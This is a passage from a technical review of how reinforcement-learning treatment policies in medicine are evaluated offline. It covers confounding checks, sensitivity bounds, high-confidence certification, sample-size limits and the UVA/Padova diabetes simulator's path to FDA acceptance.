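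The choice of reward raises problems apart from confounding. Trying 14 reward designs gives a developer 14 chances of a favourable result. Adjusting for this lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.0036, and at that level the gain of +0.0101 is still significant but the gain of +0.0069 is not. Disability at three months may also be a poor outcome for judging clot-preventing drugs, because it largely reflects the last stroke, whereas the drugs mainly prevent the next one. Finally, the analysis left out about 4,900 patients admitted in the same period because they had no three-month score, and their strokes had been more severe on average.

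### Why a high E-value missed the problem

Before correcting the reward, Rhee ran a common check for hidden confounding. The *E-value*, which Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding proposed in 2017, is the smallest strength of association that an unrecorded factor would need with both treatment and outcome to explain a result away. For a risk ratio RR above 1,

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

If treated patients are twice as likely to recover, the E-value is 3.4. This means that to explain the whole difference, an unrecorded factor would have to be associated with both treatment and recovery by risk ratios of at least 3.4 each. The gain of +0.0101 had an E-value of 18.37, which would normally suggest that no plausible unrecorded factor could account for it.

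But an E-value only covers factors missing from the analysis. Stroke severity was in the registry, and the calculation assumes the estimate has already been adjusted for it properly. If the adjustment was poor, the E-value can't reveal it.

The E-value of 18.37 is also odd because of how Rhee calculated it. A difference between policy values has no risk ratio, so Rhee substituted an approximation, exp(gain ÷ standard error), which rises as the estimate becomes more precise. The same gain has an E-value of 18, 36 or 302, depending on whether the 15 cross-validation results count as 3, 5 or 15 independent ones. The strength of a hidden cause can't depend on how the analyst counts the results, so the number is closer to a transformed p-value. Rhee acknowledges that the conversion is non-standard and probably gives values that are too high. This case is therefore only weak evidence against E-values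 in general, but it is a good reason to check how the analyst calculated an E-value before accepting it.

### The six-step checklist and its limits

Rhee turned this experience into a checklist for anyone claiming that a learned policy beats clinicians.

| Step | Result in the stroke registry |
|---|---|
| 1. Confirm the value with FQE, and don't interpret a direct estimate alone if it is at least twice as large | Direct estimates were 5 to 131 times as large |
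| 2. Require an effective sample size of at least 10% of the records for importance sampling | 0.21%, or about 94 patients |
| 3. Calculate an E-value, as a necessary but insufficient check | 18.37 |
| 4. Remove baseline prognosis from the reward and evaluate again | The gain fell from +0.0101 to +0.0025 |
| 5. Repeat the comparison with methods outside reinforcement learning | The estimated benefit of statins fell by 75%; no treatment significantly reduced repeat ischaemic strokes |
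| 6. Check whether results hold across subgroups | The estimated statin effect was 4.6 times as large in severe strokes; differences between hospitals disappeared |

The fifth step produced an example of ordinary confounding. Among patients with an irregular heartbeat, those who received anticoagulants, which doctors prescribe to prevent strokes, had a recurrent stroke rate about one percentage point higher. Rhee warns against blaming the drugs, because the patients who received them had suffered worse initial strokes. The statin result is more ambiguous. A small benefit remained after the correction, and some of it may be real, since trials have found that statins help after a stroke.

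The study has several limits. Its data come from one registry of 20 specialist Korean hospitals that follow guidelines closely, which leaves a policy little to improve. About 98% of the recorded features did not change between the two decisions, so the problem was barely sequential. Only one algorithm went through the main reward tests. The correction may have removed up to 27% of any true treatment effect, and Rhee describes it as a "diagnostic stress test", which can cast doubt on a gain but can't estimate the treatment's causal effect. The final confidence interval runs from −0.002 to +0.007, so a very small benefit remains possible. Nobody has yet validated the checklist on other data. Rhee works for a medical AI company.

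Rhee also applied the checklist to three widely cited papers, including the AI Clinician study, and found that none had reported FQE or a comparable check. Their evidence is therefore incomplete, and it remains unclear whether their policies were good.

### Checking whether the treatment groups are comparable

Medical statisticians have an older test, called *covariate balance*. The analyst models how doctors chose treatments, then weights each patient by the inverse of the probability of the treatment they received. If the model is correct, patients who got the drug and patients who didn't should then have the same average age, blood pressure and so on. If they still differ, the analyst has no good reason to attribute a difference in survival to the drug.

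In *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes*, Spear, Pope and Sebire applied this test to the standard sepsis data. On held-out patients, weighting made the groups more alike for only the first two time steps, which is eight hours of treatment. After that it made them less alike. One reason is that with 25 possible actions there are 625 treatment sequences after two decisions and 390,625 after four, so hardly any patients share a sequence. When the possible actions were reduced to five fluid doses, the improvement lasted four steps.

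The groups also failed the usual test of balance, a standardised difference below 0.25, but this means little because the study divided the difference by its standard error, where earlier studies divided it by the spread of the characteristic. This makes the threshold much harder to meet, and chance alone would put most comparisons above 0.25 even if the groups were perfectly balanced. The comparison between weighted and unweighted groups is more informative.

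Analysts usually limit extreme weights by *clipping* them at a ceiling or *normalising* them so that they sum to one. Both can make balance look better than it is. Suppose the ceiling is 100. After 18 decisions, one patient may have a weight of about 600 and another a weight of about 262,000, and clipping sets both to 100. Once every patient has the same weight, weighting no longer changes how similar the groups are. A graph of improvement in balance over time then levels off near zero when it should fall steeply, so balance appears to have held.

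Normalising the weights has the same effect for a different reason. When only one patient remains with a given treatment sequence, that patient's normalised weight is 1, whatever the original weight was. Weighted importance sampling also normalises the weights, which keeps the value estimate within a sensible range but stops the check on that estimate from working.

Passing the test is necessary but far from sufficient. A correct model of how doctors respond to the recorded features will balance those features regardless of what is missing, so passing does not rule out hidden confounding, although Spear and colleagues suggest that the test can detect it. In the 1,000-patient example, the recorded features balance perfectly because every patient's record is identical, yet the estimate is off by 12 percentage points.

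### Putting bounds on hidden confounding

No test on the records can rule out an unrecorded cause, but an analyst can calculate how far a cause of a given strength could shift the estimate of a policy's value. This calculation, called *sensitivity analysis*, replaces the single estimate with a range.

Kallus and Zhou (2020), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, define the strength Γ (gamma) by a limit on the odds of each action:

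1/Γ ≤ (odds of the action given the record and the hidden factor) / (odds given the record alone) ≤ Γ

Γ = 1 means there is no hidden confounding. In the example, the recorded odds of getting the drug are even. If Γ = 2, any patient's true chance of getting it could lie anywhere between 33% and 67%, so the correct weight for an untreated patient lies between 1.5 and 3 rather than exactly 2. In the worst case, all 90 untreated patients who died should have had a weight of 3. They would then represent 270 of the 1,000 patients, and survival under the withholding policy would be 73%. The same calculation gives the other limits.

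| Γ | Possible chance of getting the drug | Survival if the policy always withholds it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 82% |
| 2 | 33% to 67% | 73% to 86.5% |
| 4 | 20% to 80% | 55% to 89% |

The doctors achieve 72.5%, so the policy's advantage is secure only up to a Γ of about 2.06. Namkoong and colleagues call this kind of crossing point the *design sensitivity*. The hidden factor in the example has a strength of 4, and the range for Γ = 4 includes the true value of 70%. Studies define Γ differently, so a reader needs to check which definition each one uses. Namkoong and colleagues compare two patients with the same record but different hidden factors, and on their scale the same example has a Γ of 16.

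Repeated decisions make the ranges much wider. Namkoong and colleagues illustrate this with a treatment that has no effect. Half the patients will do well and half badly, and doctors can sense which patients are which, so they treat the first group more often. With Γ = 2 on their scale, a patient who will do well has a 59% chance of treatment at each decision, and one who will do badly has a 41% chance. After 18 decisions, among patients treated every time, 512 do well for each one who does badly. The treatment then appears to have a success rate of 99.8%, when the true rate is 50%, and even unlimited data would not correct the error.

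One method for evaluating policies under hidden confounding gets useful bounds by assuming that the hidden factor affects only one known decision. In a sepsis simulator, that decision was whether to give antibiotics on arrival, after which staff followed protocols based on recorded measurements. The true confounding strength was 5, and the method could still show that early antibiotics were better for any assumed strength (Γ) up to 5.6, while a cruder bound failed at 1.75. In a second simulation, of speech therapy for autistic children, ordinary evaluation ranked the worse of two policies higher, and the bounds at Γ = 2 correctly showed that confounding could explain this ranking. But both simulators were built to satisfy the one-decision assumption. It may be reasonable for antibiotics on arrival, but it isn't for fluids and vasopressors, which doctors reconsider every few hours with the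 patient in front of them.

Kallus and Zhou allow confounding at every step but assume that earlier treatment does not influence the hidden factor. That factor could be a patient's income or a random event that affects only one decision. They warn that without some such restriction, the analyst may have to be "exponentially conservative". Sepsis treatment can violate this assumption. Too much fluid can leave a patient short of breath, and a nurse may notice this and change the next dose without anybody recording why. Bruns-Smith and Zhou (2023), in *Robust Fitted-Q-Evaluation and Iteration under Sequentially Exogenous Unobserved Confounders*, make a similar assumption and build the worst case into FQE. At each step, their method replaces the expected future outcome with a more pessimistic average, and Γ controls how pessimistic it is. They applied the method to real sepsis records, and an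 evaluator can compare the result directly with ordinary FQE.

### What a regulator could ask to see

The range of values a sensitivity analysis produces depends on the assumed Γ. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a narrow range as a sign that the estimate is trustworthy, but an analyst can make any range narrow by assuming a small Γ. Bruns-Smith and Zhou state that the records cannot test this assumption. A regulator should therefore ask for a curve showing how the range widens as Γ rises and at what Γ the gain over current care disappears. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (Hess, Frauen and colleagues, 2025) provides bounds on a candidate policy's gain over a baseline such as standard care, which are more useful to a regulator than bounds on the candidate's value alone.

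The sponsor should also have to say what a realistic Γ would be. One way is to compare it with the influence of a recorded factor, such as lactate. The analyst can remove lactate from the model of the doctors' choices and measure how much the predicted odds of each dose change. If the odds change by a factor of 2 and the policy's advantage disappears at Γ = 1.3, an unrecorded factor much weaker than lactate could explain the whole advantage. Doctors who made such decisions can then say whether they relied on anything that important without recording it. It would be best to ask them before anyone sees the results.

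Analysts have a firmer basis for choosing Γ when something in the data was randomised. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) uses a job-training study that assigned eligibility at random, which gives a lower limit on the benefit that does not depend on complete records. The analyst then picks the smallest Γ at which the sensitivity analysis gives a lower limit no higher than this one. Few hospital datasets contain anything similar, although a shortage or a staggered change of protocol might sometimes approximate random assignment.

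To assess balance, reviewers need the unclipped results at every time step and the number of patients behind each comparison. To assess the reward, they need a definition fixed before training, the results for every alternative the developer tried, and an evaluation of one unchanged policy under each alternative. That evaluation would remove a major ambiguity in the stroke study.

A sepsis dosing policy would probably do badly on much of this, because doctors treating sepsis make many discretionary decisions and the evidence of balance covers only the first eight hours. These weaknesses need not prevent a small trial, since randomisation deals with hidden causes directly, but they are a strong reason not to grant marketing permission on the records alone.

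## Statistical guarantees from past records and their limits

Even if the records contain every important reason for the doctors' decisions, a candidate policy's estimated value could be too high by chance, because the estimate depends on which patients were sampled. A certificate guards against this by replacing the estimate with a *lower confidence bound*, a figure that the true value exceeds with a stated probability if the assumptions hold.

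### The acceptance rule

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, showed how to calculate such a bound from importance-weighted records. The same three researchers built it into a procedure for accepting or rejecting learned policies in *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (2015):

1. Split the records into a training set and a test set. They used one fifth for training and the rest for testing.
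2. Use the training set to choose a single candidate, favouring policies that seem likely to pass the test.
3. Calculate a lower bound on the candidate's value from the test set.
4. Accept the candidate if the bound is high enough. Otherwise return "no solution found" and keep the current policy.

The rule in the last step is

L(π) ≥ V(b) + m

Here L(π) is the lower bound, V(b) is the behaviour policy's value and m is a margin. If doctors achieve 80% survival and the margin is two percentage points, the candidate policy's lower bound must be at least 82%. If that bound lies five points below the estimate, the estimate must be at least 87%.

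"No solution found" may mean that the candidate policy is bad or only that the records are too few to tell. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) points out that a procedure that always gave this answer would satisfy the guarantee, so a developer also has to show that the procedure sometimes finds an improvement.

The procedure has an error rate, δ, which limits how often it accepts a policy that falls short. The chance that an accepted policy is bad can be much higher than δ. Suppose developers submit 1,000 candidates, and 900 are no better than current practice. With δ = 5%, up to 45 of those 900 pass on average. If half of the 100 better candidates also pass, as many as 45 of the 95 accepted policies (47%) should have failed.

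Haroon and Fleming (2026) give a similar warning about the certificate in *Certified Safety Curation*, which also covers less than its name might suggest. It uses 200 yes-or-no safety judgements to limit the share of unsafe examples in the training data, but it does not guarantee anything about the policy learned from that data. In their main tests, the method issued certificates on four of 15 benchmark tasks, although the learned policies stayed within the safety limit on 12.

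The 2015 procedure lets the user choose both the threshold and δ. In their experiments, Thomas and colleagues set δ at 5% and the threshold at the existing policy's estimated value, with no margin. For a medical device, the user would be a company that gains from lenient settings, so a regulator should set or agree to both numbers before anyone runs the test. A positive margin makes sense if the new policy has costs or risks that aren't reflected in the measured outcome.

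Research on *safe policy improvement* often uses a negative margin instead. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026) explain in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* that the new policy must, with high probability, be no worse than the old one by more than an allowed loss. Despite the name, a policy can pass even if it is slightly worse than current practice.

### How many records a guarantee needs

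The simplest bound is Hoeffding's. For outcomes between 0 and 1,

L = estimate − B × √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

where n is the number of test records and B is the largest possible importance weight. The part after the minus sign is the half-width, h. Rearranging gives the number of records needed:

n = B² × ln(1/δ) / 2h²

Suppose δ is 5%, h is 0.05, and doctors took the candidate's action 20% of the time at every decision. With one decision, B is 1/0.2 = 5, and n is 25 × 3.00 / 0.005, or about 15,000 records. With five decisions, B is 5⁵ = 3,125, and n is about 5.9 billion.

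Even with that many records, many good policies would fail the test. With no margin, a candidate that truly improves survival by five points would pass only about half the time. Halving h takes four times as many records, while lowering the error rate from 5% to 1% takes only 54% more.

Hoeffding's bound is so demanding because it allows for the largest possible weight, even if nothing close to it ever occurs. Thomas and colleagues showed this with 100,000 simulated records from a standard test problem, in which software has up to 20 decisions to drive an underpowered car out of a valley. A weight could exceed a billion, but the largest weighted outcome in the data was about 316 and the average was 0.191. The quantity being estimated cannot be below zero, yet Hoeffding's 95% lower bound was −5,831,000.

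Their own method gave a bound of 0.154. It caps every weighted outcome at a threshold chosen using a separate twentieth of the records. Capping can only lower the average, so the result is still a valid lower bound. Clipping weights can hide poor balance between treatment groups, but here it can only bias the estimate downward. Missing overlap also biases it downward, because outcomes of actions that doctors never took count as zero. Both arguments require outcomes that are never negative. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that other scales must first be shifted, as the AI Clinician's scale from −100 to +100 would have to be.

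The improved bound still needs a lot of data. In a simulation of online advertising with 20 decisions per visitor, the candidate policy raised expected clicks from 0.0765 to 0.086 per visitor. Thomas and colleagues needed two million records to certify any improvement, and even then the bound was only 0.077. A large website can collect that many records in days, but an intensive-care unit cannot.

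### Ways to reduce the number

A developer can use a tighter bound, choose a policy closer to current practice, or both. The table keeps five decisions, a 5% error rate and a half-width of 0.05. Its last column uses an *empirical Bernstein* bound, which accounts for how much the weighted outcomes actually vary. That column assumes that 80% of patients would survive under the candidate policy.

| How often doctors took the candidate's action | Largest weight | Records needed (Hoeffding) | Records needed (Bernstein) |
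|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3,125 | 5.9 billion | 8.4 million |
| 50% | 32 | 614,000 | 84,000 |
| 80% | 3.1 | 5,600 | 6,300 |

The better bound reduces the number of records required by a factor of about 700 in the first row and not at all in the last. Keeping the policy close to existing practice helps far more. For the 18 decisions in a full sepsis record, Hoeffding's bound requires about 1.8 million records at 80% agreement but only about 27,000 at 90%, which a large hospital database could supply.

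*High Confidence Policy Improvement* makes certification more practical by mixing the candidate with the current policy. If the mixture follows the candidate at a random 10% of decisions and the doctors' usual pattern at the rest, the largest weight in the first row falls from 3,125 to 5.4, and 17,000 records are enough for the same half-width. But the gain also shrinks, to roughly a tenth if each decision contributes separately, and detecting a gain that small takes 100 times as many records, or 1.7 million. That is still far fewer than the 5.9 billion needed without mixing, but the certificate would cover only the mixture.

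Stronger assumptions can also reduce the number of records needed. In the car problem, the 2015 procedure needed 900 records with the strict bound. A repeated version found improvements with as few as 50 by using the *bootstrap*, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data. The bootstrap's true error rate can exceed the stated one, so Thomas and colleagues call this version only "semi-safe", though fewer than 0.6% of its decisions in the car problem were wrong. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* suggests the reduction could be larger if the recorded state captures everything relevant about a patient's past, because the best achievable variance then grows polynomially with the number of decisions instead of exponentially. Fitted Q-evaluation relies on the same condition, which is doubtful for sepsis. *PERRY* (2025) offers two ways to build confidence intervals from a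 mixture of real and synthetic records.

### Changing only what the records support

A new policy can keep to current practice where the records are thin. *Baseline bootstrapping*, a method of safe policy improvement, counts how often each action appears in each state. If an action is too rare in a state, the new policy keeps the doctors' probability of choosing it there. It gives the remaining probability to whichever well-recorded action looks best.

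The AI Clinician's cutoff for "too rare" was five appearances. If an action appears five times in a state, the 95% Hoeffding interval for the chance of any particular next state extends 61 percentage points either side of the estimate. With 1,000 appearances the margin is still four points, and a guarantee for the whole policy needs all such intervals to hold at once. Galesloot and colleagues call the amount of data needed for a tight guarantee "prohibitively large". *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) reduces the amount by using known structure in the problem. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* explains that certifying one fixed policy is also easier than finding the best one, because the records need to cover only the situations that the fixed policy would lead to.

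Baseline bootstrapping assumes that current practice is safe, which is questionable for sepsis. Galesloot and colleagues therefore add a *shield*. Their software calculates a range for each transition probability, uses the worst case within those ranges, and removes actions that leave too small a chance of reaching a target state without passing through an unsafe one. On four benchmarks, the shield usually improved both average and worst-case results, especially when data were scarce. But someone must first list the unsafe states and the possible transitions, and nobody has that information for patients in septic shock.

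*Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that lets a policy abstain, in which case the patient gets the baseline treatment. The method accepts the policy only if the lower bound on its gain over the baseline is above zero. Patients whom both policies treat alike add nothing to the difference, so abstaining removes noise as well as risk. In more than 2,000 simulated runs, the method wrongly accepted a policy at most 5% of the time. It beat the alternatives with at least 1,000 records, but a simpler method did better with 500 or fewer. It handles only a single yes-or-no treatment, so it would have to be extended considerably to handle repeated dosing.

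Language-model researchers have adopted the same kind of rule for "best-of-N" selection, in which a model generates N answers and a scoring system picks one. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) chooses N by calculating lower bounds on the gain for all candidate values of N at once, and returns to a single answer if no bound is above zero. Its no-harm guarantee is *asymptotic*, meaning it holds in the limit of very large samples and is only approximate for real samples.

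### Named harms and rare harms

A policy can raise average survival while making a particular injury more common. *Seldonian algorithms*, named after a character in Isaac Asimov's fiction, let the user set a separate limit for each harm. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, write the requirement as

Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

Here a(D) is the policy that algorithm a produces from data D, and g is positive when the policy causes more of the harm than the user allows. A typical Seldonian algorithm follows the steps above, with a test for every harm, and returns "no solution found" if any test fails.

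One test of the Seldonian algorithm used simulated patients with type 1 diabetes and policies that calculate the insulin dose before a meal. The user's constraint was that low blood sugar, which can cause coma or death, must not become more common. An ordinary learning algorithm often broke this constraint even though its objective penalised low blood sugar. The Seldonian algorithm never broke it in 200 trials, and it found better policies with one to five months of data.

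But high blood sugar increased, because the algorithm had no constraint against it. When the researchers constrained high blood sugar instead, the algorithm returned "no solution found" every time. This was correct, because each of the 27 options would have either broken the new constraint or worsened the overall score. The researchers say the framework doesn't address harms "that the user never considered", and they recommend more realistic simulations before any clinical use.

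Very rare harms need a different calculation. If each patient independently has probability p of being harmed, the chance of seeing no harm in n patients is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives n ≈ 3/p, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. To rule out a rate above 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence, an evaluator needs about 30,000 patients with no harm among them. If one patient is harmed, the number needed rises to about 47,000.

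These must be patients who received the candidate's treatment. The AI Clinician's test set had 79,073 admissions, but if every record were full-length and doctors had agreed with the policy 90% of the time at each decision, only about 12,000 would match it throughout. With no events among them, an evaluator could rule out only rates above about 1 in 4,000. The patients' outcomes must also be independent, but a software fault that affects one hospital's measurements could harm many patients together. The event must be recognisable too. An extra death in every 10,000 patients would be undetectable among the thousands who die of sepsis anyway, so the rule is more useful for distinctive injuries.

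### Testing many candidates on the same records

The guarantee covers one test of one candidate, but developers rarely run only one test. If they test 20 useless candidates, each with a 5% chance of passing by mistake, the chance that at least one passes is 64% when the errors are independent and could be higher when they are not.

When developers declare the number of tests, they can correct for it simply by dividing δ by the number of candidates, so they test each of 20 candidates at 0.25%. Under Hoeffding's bound, this only doubles the number of records needed, from 15,000 to 30,000 in the one-decision example. Sawarni and colleagues use the same correction for their five versions of each policy. *CSPI-MT* (2024) tests several candidates with calibrated error rates and reports detecting more improvements than earlier methods.

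Undeclared tests are much harder to correct for. If a candidate fails and the company changes the reward and tries again on the same patients, the test set has influenced the new candidate and is no longer independent evidence. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* includes a version that repeatedly updates a policy and reuses old test records in this way. Thomas and colleagues expect the resulting bias to be small and think a larger test set is worth the bias, but their strict guarantee holds only until the first policy change. Using fresh records for every update solves that problem, but the risk of error still accumulates. If each update has a 5% chance of a bad approval, twelve monthly updates have up to a 60% chance of at least one.

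This problem is larger in sepsis research because so many teams have developed policies on MIMIC-III. A new random split of that database keeps some patients out of the software's training data, but earlier results on those patients may have shaped the method. Testing each declared candidate once on records that a regulator or an outside hospital keeps private would provide much better evidence.

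Choosing the candidate policy with the highest estimated value also creates a *winner's curse*, because that estimate is likely to be too high by chance. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) explains that this happens even if the estimator is unbiased for each policy separately. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) warns that evaluating a policy on the same data it was learned from overstates its value.

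Splitting the data fixes this only if the final test uses recorded outcomes. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, show that splitting can fail when a model predicts the missing outcomes, even if a separate model is used for the evaluation. Two models of the same type tend to make the same systematic errors. Errors in the first lead the policy towards options that look better than they are, and the same errors in the second make those options look good in the evaluation too.

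One demonstration simulated the placement of refugees in cities and was designed so that no policy could beat random assignment. Standard model-based evaluation still showed employment gains of around 60%, within the range of 22% to 75% in published work on the real problem. Of 55 papers in the journal *Management Science* that reported gains from such policies, 53 used model-based evaluation. The published refugee gains may still be partly real, and one of the original teams has since produced estimates that don't depend on a model.

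Fitted Q-evaluation is model-based in this sense. It has ranked policies well, so it is useful for choosing a candidate in step 2, but the bound in step 3 should come from weighting the outcomes that hospitals recorded.

### What the certificate leaves out

The mathematics assumes that the behaviour policy's probabilities are known. They are known for an advertising system that logs its own random choices. For doctors' decisions, an analyst has to estimate them, and the error rate doesn't cover mistakes in that estimate.

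Confounding can lead the procedure to certify a harmful policy. In the previous section's example of 1,000 patients, the largest weight is 2, so the Hoeffding half-width is 7.7 points and the lower bound for never giving the drug is 74.3%. The doctors achieve 72.5%, so this harmful policy passes if the procedure requires no margin above the doctors' result.

The guarantee also applies only to a patient population like the one in the records. Suppose a candidate policy raises survival by ten percentage points in one group and lowers it by ten in another. If the first group makes up 70% of the records, overall survival rises by four points. In a hospital where that group makes up 40% of patients, the same policy lowers overall survival by two points. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* states this assumption and warns that its guarantees become approximate when conditions change.

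Finally, the certificate assumes that the candidate's decisions are carried out. A policy that follows the candidate only some of the time, at random, can also be certified, but doctors don't override software at random. They might accept its routine suggestions and reject the unusual ones that produced most of the estimated gain, or they might reject the dangerous ones and get better results than the bound. Which will happen cannot be determined from old records, because the doctors in them had not seen the software's advice.

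## Testing policies in simulators

A simulator gives an outcome for any action, including one that no doctor ever took. It can also run the candidate policy through a series of decisions, with each dose changing the patient's condition before the next one. Historical records allow neither. But the simulated outcomes come from equations or a trained model, so they are only as reliable as the evidence that real patients respond the same way.

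Insulin dosing for type 1 diabetes is the best-known case in which evidence from a simulator persuaded a regulator. Scientists understand how insulin lowers blood glucose, can measure the effect within minutes or hours, and can check simulated glucose curves against real ones.

### The UVA/Padova diabetes simulator

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin. Too little injected insulin damages blood vessels over years, while too much can cause a coma within hours. An *artificial pancreas* combines a glucose sensor under the skin, an insulin pump and a control algorithm. The algorithm is a decision policy because it turns sensor readings into doses.

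Researchers at the Universities of Virginia and Padova built a simulator to test such algorithms. Kovatchev, Breton and colleagues (2009), in *In Silico Preclinical Trials*, describe its parts: a model of the body, a model of the sensor's errors, and a model of the pump and of insulin's slow passage from the skin into the blood. The body model tracks glucose in two compartments:

dGp/dt = EGP + Ra − Uii − E − k₁Gp + k₂Gt

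dGt/dt = −Uid + k₁Gp − k₂Gt

Gp is the glucose in the blood and in tissues that exchange it quickly, and Gt is the glucose in slower tissues such as muscle. The liver (EGP) and food (Ra) add glucose. The brain and red blood cells use a constant amount (Uii), the kidneys remove some when the level is high (E), and k₁ and k₂ set the rate of exchange between Gp and Gt. Insulin lowers EGP and raises Uid, the uptake by muscle and fat. Further equations describe how food moves through the gut and insulin through the liver.

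A virtual patient is one set of values for the model's 26 free parameters, such as how strongly insulin suppresses the liver's output. Many combinations of values produce the same glucose curve, so glucose readings alone can't identify them. To identify the values, the developers used a study of 204 people who ate a meal containing chemically labelled glucose while researchers infused two other labelled forms (Visentin, 2016, *In Silico Testing of Artificial Pancreas and New Type 1 Diabetes Treatments*). The labels allowed separate estimates of the glucose coming from the meal, coming from the liver and going into the tissues.

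None of the 204 people had diabetes. *The UVA/PADOVA Type 1 Diabetes Simulator* (Dalla Man, Micheletto and colleagues, 2014) describes how the team kept the variation and correlations found in non-diabetic adults but changed some of the averages, for example by raising baseline glucose production. The team then assumed higher insulin sensitivity for children and lower for adolescents, and drew 100 virtual patients at random for each age group. Virtual patients of all ages are therefore based on adjusted data from adults without diabetes.

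### From simulation to human trials

On 18 January 2008, the FDA accepted the UVA/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator as a substitute for animal trials in the preclinical testing of insulin controllers. On 17 April, it granted the University of Virginia an investigational device exemption for a trial on people, with simulation as the only evidence that the algorithm was safe and effective. An ethics committee in Padova approved a trial on 20 May, according to Cobelli (2022), in *The FDA Accepted Uva/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator*.

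Simulator results could therefore help to gain permission for clinical trials. Kovatchev and colleagues call simulation a prerequisite for these trials, not a substitute for them, and they considered it premature to describe the simulator as FDA-approved. Later papers often describe it that way. *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter* (2026) uses the phrase to support its tests, but it ran them on an open-source reimplementation with 30 virtual patients, not the version the FDA reviewed.

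The first human studies, in Virginia, Padova and Montpellier, compared the algorithm with patients' own supervised dosing in 20 adults during short hospital stays. Overnight episodes of low glucose fell from 23 with the patients' own dosing to 5 with the algorithm. A commercial system derived from it still went through a six-month randomised trial with 168 people before the FDA allowed its sale in 2019.

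Simulation is especially useful for emergencies that would be unethical to stage. Kovatchev and colleagues simulated an insulin pump that jams at its maximum rate and delivers all 300 units it holds. A very insulin-sensitive patient's glucose would fall to 70 mg/dL, the usual threshold for low glucose, in 37.5 minutes, while a very insensitive patient's would take more than two hours. A designer can use these figures to decide how quickly an alarm must sound.

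An artificial pancreas research consortium also had an independent organisation, the Jaeb Center, run its members' algorithms on a full copy of the simulator before the members applied to the FDA. The centre could accept an algorithm, reject it or ask for revisions. Cobelli counts 140 submitted versions from about 16 projects, roughly nine per project. Independent testing is better than letting developers evaluate their own algorithms, but repeated revision can still fit an algorithm to the quirks of the same 300 virtual patients.

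### How regulators judge a model's credibility

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers published V&V 40, a general method for judging such models, in 2018, and the FDA built its 2023 guidance on computational modelling around the same ideas. In both documents, the evidence a model needs depends on the decision it will support, so neither sets a single pass mark. The right-hand column applies the method to an insulin controller that has not yet been tried on people.

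| Element | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Question of interest | The decision that somebody has to make | Is the controller safe enough for a one-day trial in hospital? |
| Context of use | The model's exact role in answering it | Simulated adults eating one meal take the place of animal tests |
| Model risk | The model's influence on the decision, combined with the harm if the decision is wrong | High influence, since there is no other evidence; limited harm, since staff are watching |
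| Verification | Whether the software solves its equations correctly | Halving the time step leaves the glucose curve unchanged |
| Validation | Whether the results match reality | Simulated and measured glucose agree after the same meal and dose |
| Uncertainty | How far the answer could move if the inputs are wrong | The range of results across plausible insulin sensitivities and sensor errors |

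The FDA could reasonably accept the 2008 simulator for a hospital trial and still refuse to rely on it for home use. The equations would be the same, but the model risk would be higher at home, where a dangerous dose might go unnoticed overnight.

The original team had checked that the simulator could reproduce some glucose curves from clinical studies, but a systematic comparison with type 1 patients came only later. Visentin took 96 glucose curves recorded after meals in 24 patients, gave all 100 virtual adults the same meals and insulin, and kept the best match for each curve. When glucose was normal or high, more than 99% of the simulated points were accurate or had harmless errors. When it was low, the figure for the 2008 version was only 40.7%. The real patients had 37 episodes of low glucose, while their 2008 matches had 19. The accepted simulator was therefore least reliable at low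 glucose, which is the main danger of an automated insulin pump.

The developers had already revised the model in 2013, making insulin act more strongly when glucose is low and adding glucagon, the hormone that raises glucose. The figure for low glucose rose to 86.4%, and the number of episodes rose to 32. Even this test is lenient, because choosing the best of 100 matches shows only that some virtual adult resembles each patient. Visentin found that no single virtual adult could match the same person at both dinner and breakfast.

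This is probably because insulin sensitivity changes during the day, while both early versions held it constant. Dalla Man and colleagues therefore state that the FDA's acceptance covered only a single meal, and that simulations of several meals would be unrealistic. A 2017 version added daily rhythms, according to *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes* (2026). *A metamodel-based flexible insulin therapy for type 1 diabetes patients* (2022) points out that exercise is another gap. A controller that does well in the simulator may still be unsafe for someone who runs after lunch.

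### A simulated trial of regular time steps

Researchers can also use a simulator to test their methods for learning and evaluating policies, because it supplies the true result for comparison. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) uses the open-source diabetes simulator to examine the effect of dividing irregular records into equal blocks of time, a standard step in sepsis research. Of 50 healthcare studies reviewed in the paper, 43 used data divided this way, and 45 had only retrospective evidence for their policies.

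Dividing patient records into equal blocks of time can reverse cause and effect. Suppose a nurse sees high glucose at 10:00 and increases the insulin at 10:14. To keep the software from using readings taken after a dose, researchers pair the average dose from 8:00 to 12:00 with the average glucose from 4:00 to 8:00. The 10:00 reading then appears to come after the increase it prompted, as if insulin had raised the patient's glucose. Frost and colleagues examined the records of 12,238 intensive-care patients on insulin infusions and found that even one-hour blocks reversed more than 70% of such pairs. The median delay between a high reading and the response was 14 minutes, and two events that close together fall into the same four-hour block about 94% of the time.

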